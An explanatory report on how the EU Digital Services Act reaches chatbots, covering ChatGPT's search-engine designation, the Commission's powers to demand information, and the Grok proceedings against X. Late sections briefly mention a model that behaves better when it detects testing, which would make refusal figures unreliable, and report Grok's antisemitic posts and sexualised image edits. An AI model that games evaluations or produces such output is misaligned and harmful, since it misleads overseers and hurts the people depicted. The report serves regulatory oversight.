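
The Digital Services Act covers chatbots that are part of a service it already regulates and chatbots that search the web. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first standalone chatbot under the Commission's direct supervision. For smaller chatbots that the Act covers, the main supervisor is a national authority. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users publish anything may be outside the Act.

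### The Act's categories

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. There are three types. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. A hosting service that also makes the information public at the user's request, such as a social network or marketplace, is an online platform.

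Article 3(j), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users "perform searches of, in principle, all websites" on any subject, and responds "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be found". The definition does not say which of the three types of intermediary service a search engine belongs to, so its classification is unclear.

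A chatbot that writes its own answers fits none of these categories neatly. The user provides the prompt but the company's model produces the reply, so the definition of a hosting service covers the prompt at most. Normally nobody else sees the exchange, so the chatbot is not an online platform either. The definition of a search engine fits well enough when the chatbot searches the web, but is harder to apply when the model answers from what it learned in training.

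According to Recital 29 in the Act's explanatory preamble, whether a service is a conduit, a cache or a host depends on its technical functions, which may change over time. A software update could therefore change a chatbot's legal position.

### Chatbots inside designated services

The simplest way for a chatbot to come under the Commission's supervision is to be part of a service that the Commission has already designated. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company integrated them into such a service. Two examples are Grok on X and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search.

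A chatbot covered through a designated service does not need 45 million users of its own, and it does not have to be classified as a host, a platform or a search engine. The provider of the designated service must assess the risks that arise from the design and functioning of that service "and its related systems". The Commission's investigation of Grok depends on this duty. Researchers can also benefit from this coverage. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is using the Act's data access rules to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

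The Act covers a chatbot integrated into another service only because of its connection to that service. X has to assess what Grok does on X, but it is much less clear that X has to assess what people do with the separate Grok app, which another company provides. It is also unclear whether Google has to assess its standalone Gemini app, since the Commission designated Google Search and not Gemini.

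ChatGPT was not built into another service, so the Commission had to decide which category it belonged to. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

### The designation of ChatGPT

Every six months, providers of online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly number of EU users. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That was more than two and a half times the threshold of 45 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models could fall under the Act but that the Commission had to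 analyse them "case-by-case", GDN Online reported.

The analysis took ten months. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a new user figure of 159.1 million in April 2026 and that the Commission was still undecided. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure as 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

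The European Commission's public reasoning for designating ChatGPT is very short. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes from this that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The announcement does not explain how much a chatbot must search to qualify, or discuss whether a written answer is a search result.

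OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the extra duties. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being. It will also have to undergo annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to internal data (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Until the deadline, OpenAI is not required to have a risk assessment that the Commission could request.

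The Act already applied to ChatGPT before August. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, say that the Commission has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024, as has OpenAI in its own reports. Those duties are much lighter and do not include an assessment of systemic risks.

### All of ChatGPT, or only its search function?

The Commission's announcement names the whole product, ChatGPT, as the designated service. It does not mention "ChatGPT search" as a separate service or exempt conversations that do not involve the web. ChatGPT qualifies because it can search, but the announcement does not say whether the search engine duties also apply to the rest of the product.

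OpenAI describes the designation more narrowly. A spokesperson said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service" under the Act and that the company was preparing to comply (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). OpenAI also counts only users of its search features. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the Act should cover a request for the names of election candidates, but may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for.

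Recital 15 gives OpenAI some support. If a company provides several services and only some are within the Act's scope, the rules apply only to those. This helps OpenAI if search and conversation are separate services. But the Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service", in the singular, which suggests that it sees one service with two functions.

By contrast, Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, so a designation that names a product need not cover everything the product does. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, however, because recital 14 expressly excludes private messaging between people from the definition of an online platform, and no recital does the same for conversations with a model.

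Suppose the Commission wanted to know how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to a teenager who mentions suicide. If the designation covers the whole product, the question is clearly about a risk to children on the designated service. If it covers only search, OpenAI could give figures only for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. It could presumably separate these from the rest, since it already counts its search users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so more than half would be left out.

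Even on the narrow reading, the Commission could demand quite a lot of information. In its announcement, it claims investigative powers over the functions behind the service and "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function itself as a related system of ChatGPT's search engine. A less ambitious argument would be that the same model and classifiers handle conversations with and without search, so the Commission cannot assess the search function without information about them. That would justify questions about how OpenAI trained and tested the model, but it might not justify a demand for statistics on conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web.

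Ofcom has a similar difficulty with chatbots that search, but the Commission is in a somewhat better position because it has designated the whole product. The EU duty also covers the systems around a service as well as the material in its results.

### The dispute over classification

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) made the case for calling ChatGPT a search engine based on how it functions, six months before the designation. Article 3(j) allows results "in any format", so a provider does not have to return a list of links. People also use chatbots for what they used to do with search engines. The paper adds that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to deciding who counted as the provider when it fined X €120 million in December 2025.

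The article also relies on the harm that chatbots do to news publishers, whose readers no longer click through to their sites. This argument is weaker because designation under the Act depends on whether a service meets the definition and has enough users, not on how risky it is. Such harm is still a good reason to want ChatGPT designated.

Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, agree that ChatGPT is a search engine but think it is also partly an online platform. They rely on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Creators can list these publicly for any registered user to find. OpenAI therefore stores material that a user provided and makes it available to the public at that user's request, which is what an online platform does. Ordinary prompts do not meet this test. Nor do conversations that users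 share by link, because there was no public directory in which strangers could find them.

OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature. Under Recital 13, a host should not count as a platform if publishing is a minor function of its main service, cannot technically work without that service, and is not a way of avoiding the rules. A custom GPT cannot work without ChatGPT. It is harder to judge whether a public catalogue of custom GPTs is minor, and Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. Without that number, the Commission would also struggle to show that the platform part of ChatGPT had reached 45 million users.

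Their broadest claim is that an answer from ChatGPT without web access should also count as a search, because a model's parameters hold knowledge from much of the internet and work rather like a search engine's index. To support a flexible reading, they cite recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI. But that recital describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge. It supports designating ChatGPT with search and, if anything, suggests that the searching matters. Article 3(j) also requires searches of websites, which a model without web access does not perform.

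The main objection is that a written answer is not a search result. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, "unless we completely denaturalize the notion of this kind of service". He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even if they search to produce them. The objection has some force, because a search engine helps people find what others have written, whereas a chatbot may combine ten pages into a claim that appears on none of them. Still, the phrase "in any format" in the Act's definition is broad, and conventional search engines now write summaries too.

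In 2023, Philipp Hacker and colleagues raised a related objection that a generative model cannot be a hosting service because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the output, but reply that users do provide their prompts and custom GPT instructions. OpenAI's help page gives their reply a little support, since it offers EU users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. However, OpenAI may be offering the form as a precaution, or may intend it only for shared material.

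Stan suggests a practical reason for avoiding the platform label. Platform law usually includes a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers came from someone else. This danger seems smaller than Stan suggests, because Article 6 protects a host only for information that a user provided, and recital 18 excludes information from the provider itself. OpenAI would still have had to show that its users "provided" the answers they asked for. It could try the same argument now, since recital 28 lists search engines among the services that may qualify for protection.

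### What the designation settles

With the designation, the Commission has decided that a chatbot can be a search engine even though it writes its answers and does many other things, which is broadly the functional view. The Commission had taken a similar position in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it decided that chatbots with search functions could qualify for access to Google's search data, according to Search Engine Journal.

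The designation leaves open whether a model without web access is a search engine, and whether custom GPTs also make ChatGPT a platform. The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid, which is close to Lorente and Gardhouse's term, but of their two labels, search engine and platform, it applied only the first. The decision therefore does not impose the duties specific to platforms.

A court could still disagree with the Commission, but there appear to have been no reports of OpenAI challenging the decision by early December 2026. A company normally has two months and ten days from notification to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. If the Commission notified OpenAI at the end of August, the deadline was around 10 November, although a case filed shortly before then might not yet be widely known.

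OpenAI had little reason to contest the label if it believes the label covers only search. The argument is more likely to come back if the Commission sends OpenAI a binding demand about conversations that do not involve the web, because OpenAI could challenge that demand separately.

### Smaller chatbots and chatbots without search

Under the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT, any assistant that can search the open web, including standalone Grok, would count as a search engine, whatever its size. If an assistant has fewer than 45 million users, its provider has only the general duties, and the Commission does not supervise it directly.

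How a provider counts its users could decide whether it crosses the threshold. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the model can trigger a search automatically. The choice made no difference to ChatGPT, which was far above the threshold either way. But if a rival had 60 million EU users and only half of them triggered a search, the counting method would determine whether the Commission or a national authority was in charge.

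Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the Act. A provider normally falls under the coordinator of the country where it has its main establishment. ChatGPT's main establishment is OpenAI Ireland Limited, so its coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which will continue to work with the Commission on ChatGPT. A company with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative in one of the EU countries where it offers its service, and that country's coordinator becomes responsible. If it doesn't, Article 56 lets the authorities of every member state act.

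Under Article 51, a coordinator can require information about a suspected infringement from a provider, or from anyone else in business who may reasonably know about it. The questions worth asking depend on the provider's duties, which are fairly modest for a small search-enabled chatbot. The provider must explain its content restrictions in its terms and publish a yearly report on its content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools. eSafety largely failed to get such figures from companion apps.

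The Act defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, so a filter that screens prompts clearly counts. However, a provider could argue that a filter on the model's own replies does not count, and leave that filter's error rate out of the report.

A companion app on which people publish characters for others to use is probably an online platform, for the same reason that custom GPTs might be. Under Article 28, platforms that children can use must keep them safe, so a coordinator could ask about age checks and how characters respond to young users. If the app reached 45 million EU users, the Commission could designate it.

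The case for coverage is weakest for a private companion chatbot that does not search the web. On Lorente and Gardhouse's view, it is a hosting service because it stores what users tell it, and it must at least give people a way to report illegal content. On Hacker's view, it may not be an intermediary service, in which case no coordinator could use the Act to question its provider. ChatGPT's designation does not help decide between these views.

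Small companies are also exempt from some of the rules, including the duty to publish moderation reports. The EU usually defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Nomi has seven staff, so it would probably be exempt even if the Act covered its companions.

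## What can the European Commission demand, and what has it asked about Grok?

The Commission can require designated providers to answer questions, hand over documents and data, and explain their algorithms. It can also question other companies that may know about a suspected breach, including a model's developer. It has asked X about generative AI since 2024 and about Grok by name since at least September 2025. It opened formal proceedings over Grok in January 2026. Those proceedings are pending, and X's answers are not public.

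### Requests for information

Article 67 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. Both must state their legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a reasonable deadline. The Act, as adopted in 2022, sets no minimum period for replies. In May 2024 the Commission gave X nine days to answer questions about generative AI, whereas eSafety must allow at least 28 days for a report.

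The Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine one that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply. The maximum is 1% of the company's annual income or worldwide turnover. When the Commission requires information by decision, it can also fine a company up to 1% for not answering, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company answers correctly and completely.

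Article 67 also applies to anyone acting in the course of business who "may be reasonably aware of information relating to the suspected infringement", even if they do not provide a regulated service. A company that trained a model used in a designated service seems to fit that description easily. If the Commission suspects that X did not properly assess the risks of Grok, it could ask xAI for its red-teaming results, and fine xAI for defying a binding decision.

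The main limit is that Article 67 requires a suspected infringement, which must concern a designated service. The Commission therefore could not use it to question a developer whose model no such service uses. Read literally, the Article also limits questions to the provider, because the Commission can demand only "such information", meaning information related to the suspected infringement. Ofcom's power is wider on paper because it extends to research. In practice the Commission does not seem to need a very specific suspicion, since it questioned eight services about generative AI at once in March 2024.

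### Interviews, inspections and access to data

The Commission has several other powers, and it can use them before it opens formal proceedings.

| Power | Who must comply | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request (Article 67) | Nobody has to reply | None |
| Binding decision (Article 67) | Designated providers, and others in business who may know about the suspected breach | 1%, plus daily penalties |
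| Interview (Article 68) | Only people who consent | None |
| Inspection (Article 69) | The same companies as under Article 67 | 1%, plus daily penalties |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Designated providers | 1% |
| Data access and explanations (Article 40) | Designated providers | 6% |
| Risk assessments and audit reports (Articles 34 and 42) | Designated providers | 6% |

The Commission's power to interview people is the weakest of these powers, because it can only interview those who agree. Ofcom can summon a former engineer, and eSafety can examine people on oath.

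Inspections are much stronger. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require staff to explain its IT systems and algorithms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, using coercive measures if necessary. A national court may check that the order is authentic and that the coercion is not arbitrary or excessive, but it cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. National authorities can help only on their own territory, so an inspection is of limited use if the records and engineers are in the United States.

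Under Article 72, the Commission can order a provider to give it access to databases and algorithms, explain them and retain documents. It can also appoint outside experts to help. Under Article 40, it can request data it needs to monitor compliance and require a platform such as X to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. Neither Article requires a suspected breach. For a chatbot, the power to ask about testing is probably the most useful part of Article 40, because the Commission could ask X how Grok's image editing was tested before release. If X replied that xAI did the testing and kept the results, the Commission would have to use Article 67 instead, because Articles 40 and 72 do not apply to third parties.

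The 6% figures in the table apply because refusing data under Article 40 breaches one of the Act's main duties, whereas refusing to answer a request for information is a procedural failing with a lower maximum fine. The Commission's first fine under the Act, imposed on X in December 2025, supports this reading, because it was partly for obstructing researchers' access to data under another paragraph of Article 40. The larger fine takes longer to impose, however, because the Commission must first send preliminary findings and adopt a non-compliance decision. Only then can it use daily penalties to enforce the duty.

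### Documents that providers must already have

The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to prepare certain documents whether or not the Commission asks for them. This reduces the risk that the Commission will ask for a safety assessment and find that none exists.

Designated providers must assess their systemic risks at least once a year. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over if the Commission or the national coordinator asks. They must also pay for an independent annual audit and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Under Article 42, they must send the Commission the results of the risk assessment, a list of their safety measures, the audit report and a report on how they are implementing the auditors' recommendations. They can remove confidential material from the published versions, but the Commission receives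 the full ones.

The Commission compares these reports from one year to the next. In its December 2026 findings on scam advertisements, it noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports and treated this as evidence that Meta had not learned from experience.

Article 34 requires providers to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The pre-deployment assessment, usually called an ad hoc risk assessment, matters for chatbots because they change quickly and an annual assessment can come too late. The provider must complete it before launch, so the Commission can demand it on the day the feature appears. A provider that has no assessment to send has probably already broken the law.

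In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the app's risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and within days the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok withdrew the programme, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring it back to the EU legally binding.

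The provider first judges whether a feature is "critical", a word the Act does not define. X could argue that Grok was a modest addition when it arrived, and that each later change was too small to count. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate text and images and to add context to posts. Letting users edit photographs of strangers clearly seems to be a critical change, but it is less clear whether replacing the model behind an existing feature counts as deploying a new functionality. The question will soon matter for ChatGPT too, because OpenAI changes its models often and its duties as a designated provider begin around the turn of the year.

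### The 2024 requests on generative AI

The Commission's first broad inquiry into generative AI under the Act was mostly about elections. On 14 March 2024, three months before the European Parliament elections, it sent requests to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were reducing risks such as false answers from chatbots, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

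Only the request to Bing visibly led to a binding demand about generative AI. On 17 May the Commission adopted a decision requiring Microsoft to provide, within ten days, internal documents and data missing from its first answer about two Bing features, the Copilot chatbot and an image generator. No formal proceedings over either feature seem to have followed, and the Commission did not publish what it received. The inquiry may have led companies to improve their safeguards before the elections, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

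The European Commission sent X a follow-up request on 8 May. According to the Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous transparency report and reduced the number of EU languages the team covered from 11 to seven. The Commission asked for internal documents about these cuts, and for more detail on how X had assessed and reduced the effects of generative AI tools on elections, illegal content and fundamental rights. X had until 17 May to answer the questions on moderation and AI, and until 27 May to answer the rest.

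X therefore knew by May 2024 that the Commission expected it to assess the risks of generative AI. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. X may have given the Commission an assessment privately in its answers, but it would then be hard to explain why the reports left that assessment out.

### The Grok requests and the retention order

The Commission's first known request specifically about Grok followed the chatbot's antisemitic posts in the summer of 2025. Poland's digital affairs minister wrote to the Commission on 9 July asking it to investigate, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The Commission sent X a request for information on 19 September. It included questions about the posts, according to the Commission's later press release, which IT-Online reproduced.

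News reports differ on what the Commission's questions concerned and when X answered them. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) reports that the Commission asked about antisemitic content in November and X answered in December. CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* links the request to concerns about Holocaust denial, and reports that X answered in January, in the same week as the retention order. The Commission may have sent more than one request, which would explain the differences.

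On 8 January 2026, as the sexualised images spread, a Commission spokesperson announced that X had to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times describes the order as a preventive measure. A similar order in January 2025 covered X's recommender systems, which choose the posts people see.

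A retention order stops X from deleting documents before the Commission knows what to ask for, though it does not give the Commission the documents themselves. This is especially useful for Grok because the Act's own three-year retention rule covers only documents that support a risk assessment, and X may never have carried one out for Grok. Emails about whether to release an image tool, or early test results that raised concerns, could easily fall outside that rule. The order expires on 31 December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have announced an extension.

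### The proceedings over Grok

The proceedings the European Commission opened on 26 January have two parts. In the first, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. Those risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. In the same part, the Commission is checking whether X prepared an ad hoc risk assessment report and sent it to the Commission before deploying functions that would critically affect X's risks.

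The second part extends an investigation of X's recommender systems that began in December 2023. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X wanted its AI to select the content it recommends to users. The Commission demanded more information about how this worked. The case therefore covers Grok both as a chatbot that generates material and as part of the system that recommends it to users.

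The Commission could already use its powers in Articles 67 to 69 and 72, so opening proceedings gave it few new ways to get information. It also stopped the Irish regulator from pursuing X separately for the same suspected breaches, though the regulator is supporting the Commission's case, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) notes that the Commission can now also order urgent interim measures, or accept binding commitments from X to fix the problems. If it accepted commitments and later found that X had given it false or incomplete information, it could reopen the case.

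Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided on 3 December 2026, and the Commission appears not to have issued preliminary findings. That is not unusually slow, since the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements in the case it opened against Meta in April 2024.

Little is publicly known about what the Commission has learned from X. It has described the subjects of its requests but has not published the questions in full, and professional secrecy covers much of what companies send it. So far, outsiders have learned more from X's published risk reports than from the requests. Vergnolle found that in one of these reports X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classifies its spread as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or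 three people for most of 2025. The Commission could establish the actual number by asking X a single question, much as eSafety did with Character.AI and Nomi.

### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act, for blue checkmarks it considered deceptive and for shortcomings in X's advertising archive and treatment of researchers. The decision did not concern Grok or any failure to answer a request for information. Researchers could no longer access the platform's data independently, and X's procedure for granting access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems with transparency and data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission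 accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

X is nevertheless fighting the decision, and three cases are pending at the EU's General Court. The court registered them on 16 February 2026, according to Brandstätter and Crofts (2026) in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*. Elon Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings the third. X complains that the Commission misread the Act, violated X's rights of defence and showed signs of "prosecutorial bias", according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*.

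The most important dispute for information powers is over who counts as the provider. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Commission based the fine on the worldwide turnover either of X Holdings Corp or of the businesses that Musk ultimately controls, which it treated as one economic unit. In September the United States asked to join the case on X's side, arguing that the Commission ignored the legal separation between companies and their shareholders and drew in American businesses unrelated to X. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

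X.AI Holdings has asked the court to annul the decision, at least as far as it is addressed to that company (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026). X.AI Holdings is a separate legal entity from X.AI LLC, which eSafety treats as the provider of Grok. If the court accepts the Commission's broad view of the provider, X would find it harder to say that its sister company has the Grok test results and that X cannot obtain them. The maximum fine for a false answer would also rise, because it would be 1% of a much larger turnover. If the court takes a narrower view, the Commission can still question xAI as a third party under Article 67.

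### How specific must a request be?

No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for information under the Digital Services Act. The closest guidance comes from competition law, where the Commission has had a very similar power for decades and companies have often challenged it.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a binding request for information to a cement producer. The Commission had sent a very long questionnaire that only vaguely explained the infringements it suspected. It sent this more than two years after its first inspections, when it already had enough evidence to be more precise. The ruling built on an older necessity test, which allows the Commission to request information if it can reasonably suppose that the information will help it decide whether the suspected infringement took place.

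Companies have had less success arguing that a request is too broad or too much work. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld a demand for information that the chipmaker had to compile specially. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court allowed the Commission to demand internal documents identified by lists of search terms, despite Meta's complaint that the searches would capture irrelevant and private material. The Commission had agreed to examine the documents containing sensitive personal data in a virtual data room before adding relevant ones to its file. Meta appealed the judgment.

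Most of this reasoning should carry over to Article 67, which follows the competition provision closely, including the duty to state the purpose of a request and the 1% maximum fine. The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its binding decisions, whichever law it is applying, and the principle of proportionality also applies generally. If the Commission now sent X a binding questionnaire about Grok, it would have to explain its suspicions more fully than in September 2025, because it has since had several months of proceedings and received at least one set of answers. The data room could also be a model for requests involving users' chatbot conversations, which can be extremely private.

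The necessity test may be easier to satisfy under the Digital Services Act than in competition cases. In a competition case, the Commission normally investigates particular conduct, such as an agreement to fix prices, and a document has to be relevant to that conduct. Under the Act, a designated provider has a continuing duty to assess every systemic risk from its service "diligently", and almost any test of Grok could help to show whether X did so. The Commission can also rely on Article 40, under which data only has to be necessary for monitoring compliance.

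The *Qualcomm* ruling probably does not allow the Commission to order new safety tests. Compiling existing records into a table is different from running 1,000 prompts through an image generator and counting the failures. Ofcom has an express statutory power to make companies generate information, but Articles 40 and 67 contain no such wording. The Commission might get much the same result by obtaining access to the system under Article 72 and having its own experts run the prompts, though X could dispute whether "access" to an algorithm includes using it for experiments.

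## What safety information about an AI system could these powers realistically compel?

Regulators have already obtained complaint figures, staff numbers and accounts of how companies screen training data. The wording of the three laws would probably also let them demand risk assessments, red-teaming results, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and measurements of how well filters work. Their power to demand tests of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack is much less certain. They could not demand model weights, most tests for deception or information about a company's internal use of unreleased models.

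### Twelve kinds of information

The table assumes the law covers the chatbot. In the UK, the law must also cover the output Ofcom is asking about, and in the EU the chatbot must be a designated service or part of one. "Obtained" means a regulator has published answers from AI companies. "Untested" means the wording seems to allow the demand, but no regulator has published such information about a chatbot.

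| Information | Australia | UK | EU | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports and incident counts | Reporting notice on harmful material and complaints | Information notice on illegal content or child safety | Request linked to a suspected breach | Obtained |
| Staffing | Reporting notice on enforcing the terms of use | Information notice on whether safety measures are adequate | Request linked to a suspected breach | Obtained |
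| Training-data screening | Reporting notice on section 8A of the Expectations | Information notice, if screening affects a covered risk | Article 40 or a request | Obtained |
| Pre-launch risk assessments | Some codes and standards | Information notice on the duty to assess risks | Articles 34 and 42 | Untested |
| Red-teaming results | Reporting notice for a summary, investigation for the originals | Information notice | Article 40, or a request to the developer | Untested |
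| Classifier accuracy | Reporting notice, if the provider can work it out | Information notice, with a new test if necessary | Article 40 or a request | Untested |
| System prompts | Reporting notice for a description, investigation for the text | Information notice | Article 40 or a request | Untested |
| Live test access | No clear power | Remote viewing under section 100(3) | Article 72 | Untested |
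| Dangerous-capability tests | Reporting notice, if the output would instruct people in crime | Information notice, if linked to terrorism on a covered service | Article 40 or a request, if linked to public security or health | Untested, and open to dispute |
| Model weights | No clear power | Section 100, but probably disproportionate | Articles 69 or 72, but probably disproportionate | Out of reach |
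| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Only where they bear on a covered harm | Only where they bear on a covered harm | Only where they bear on a covered harm | Mostly out of reach |
| Internal use of unreleased models | No basis | No basis until the provider plans a launch | No basis until the provider plans a launch | Out of reach |

All the published answers come from Australia. Ofcom and the Commission may hold similar figures about Grok, but they have not released them.

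Counts of user reports miss a lot of harmful material, because someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Some companies keep better figures. Chai told eSafety that it tracked how often users had conversations on prohibited topics. Character.AI mentioned "prevalence testing", which presumably means checking a sample of conversations to estimate how common harmful material is. eSafety published no results from either company, but it could ask for them specifically now that it knows these measurements exist.

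System prompts would be among the easiest documents for a company to hand over, because they already exist and are usually short. A prompt could show, for example, whether a company had told its AI companion to discourage users from ending a conversation. Nomi told eSafety that it had adjusted its system prompts to filter child abuse content better, but eSafety does not appear to have asked for the text of the prompts.

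The EU has the firmest basis for compelling risk assessments, because a designated provider must complete one before it deploys a critical feature. Few AI companies have this duty. ChatGPT is one of 28 designated services and the first generative AI service among them, according to Out-Law's *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, so no companion app is on the list. In the UK, providers of user-to-user services must likewise assess the risk of illegal content before they significantly change a service's design. Ofcom could therefore ask X for the assessment it made before it let Grok edit photographs of real people.

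A demand for a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, would probably fail on proportionality, even where the wording of the law allows it. Section 100 of the UK Act refers to "any information", which might include weights, and the Commission can copy records during an inspection. But a regulator usually wants to know how a model behaves, which it can learn from test results. Ofcom says that when it has a choice of powers, it will typically use the least burdensome one that does not compromise its objectives. A company could also point out that anyone who obtained weights leaked from the regulator could run the model, and that the leak could not be reversed.

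### Every question needs a link to a duty

A regulator needs more than a connection to AI safety to demand information. eSafety must relate its questions to the Expectations, and Ofcom to an online safety function. The Commission must either suspect a breach or be monitoring compliance with a duty. The relevant duties mostly concern illegal content, harm to children and, in the EU, the listed systemic risks. The Expectations are somewhat broader, because eSafety applies them to any harm that affects "the online safety of Australians".

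A question's link to the Expectations can be fairly indirect. eSafety gave the providers of the four companion apps a list of AI safety frameworks, which are sets of principles and controls for developing AI safely, and asked whether they used any, and none did. The question was about general governance, but eSafety tied it to the Expectations by asking about frameworks used to prevent child abuse material, self-harm material and pornography.

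The Commission made a bolder connection in its 2024 requests on generative AI. It suspected that Bing's false answers might breach the Digital Services Act (Kroet, 2024), although the Act has no rule against chatbots making things up. The Act lists harm to elections as a systemic risk, so the Commission could use that risk to ask about a general weakness of language models. No court has ruled on whether the connection was close enough.

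Tests for deception are harder to connect to a duty. They might check whether a model hides its mistakes from its developer or pursues an aim nobody gave it, but none of the three laws imposes a general duty to prevent either. A regulator could still ask about one kind of deception, in which a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. If Grok did this, X's figures on how often it refuses to make illegal images would be unreliable, so Ofcom could reasonably ask how X had ruled this out. X would then have to explain those figures, but would not have to hand over xAI's wider research on deception.

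All three laws regulate services that companies offer to the public. A model that only the developer's own staff can use has no public users, so it creates no duty for a regulator to ask about. The first exception is shortly before launch, when a designated provider may have to assess the new model's risks, and a UK provider may have to do the same for a significant change. The second is when a company uses an unreleased model to run its public service, for instance to rank posts or screen prompts, because the model is then one of that service's systems. Neither exception covers a model that a company uses to write its own software or carry out research.

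### How far does "public security" stretch?

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. The Digital Services Act does not mention these tests, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that its list of systemic risks includes negative effects on public security, public health, minors and mental well-being.

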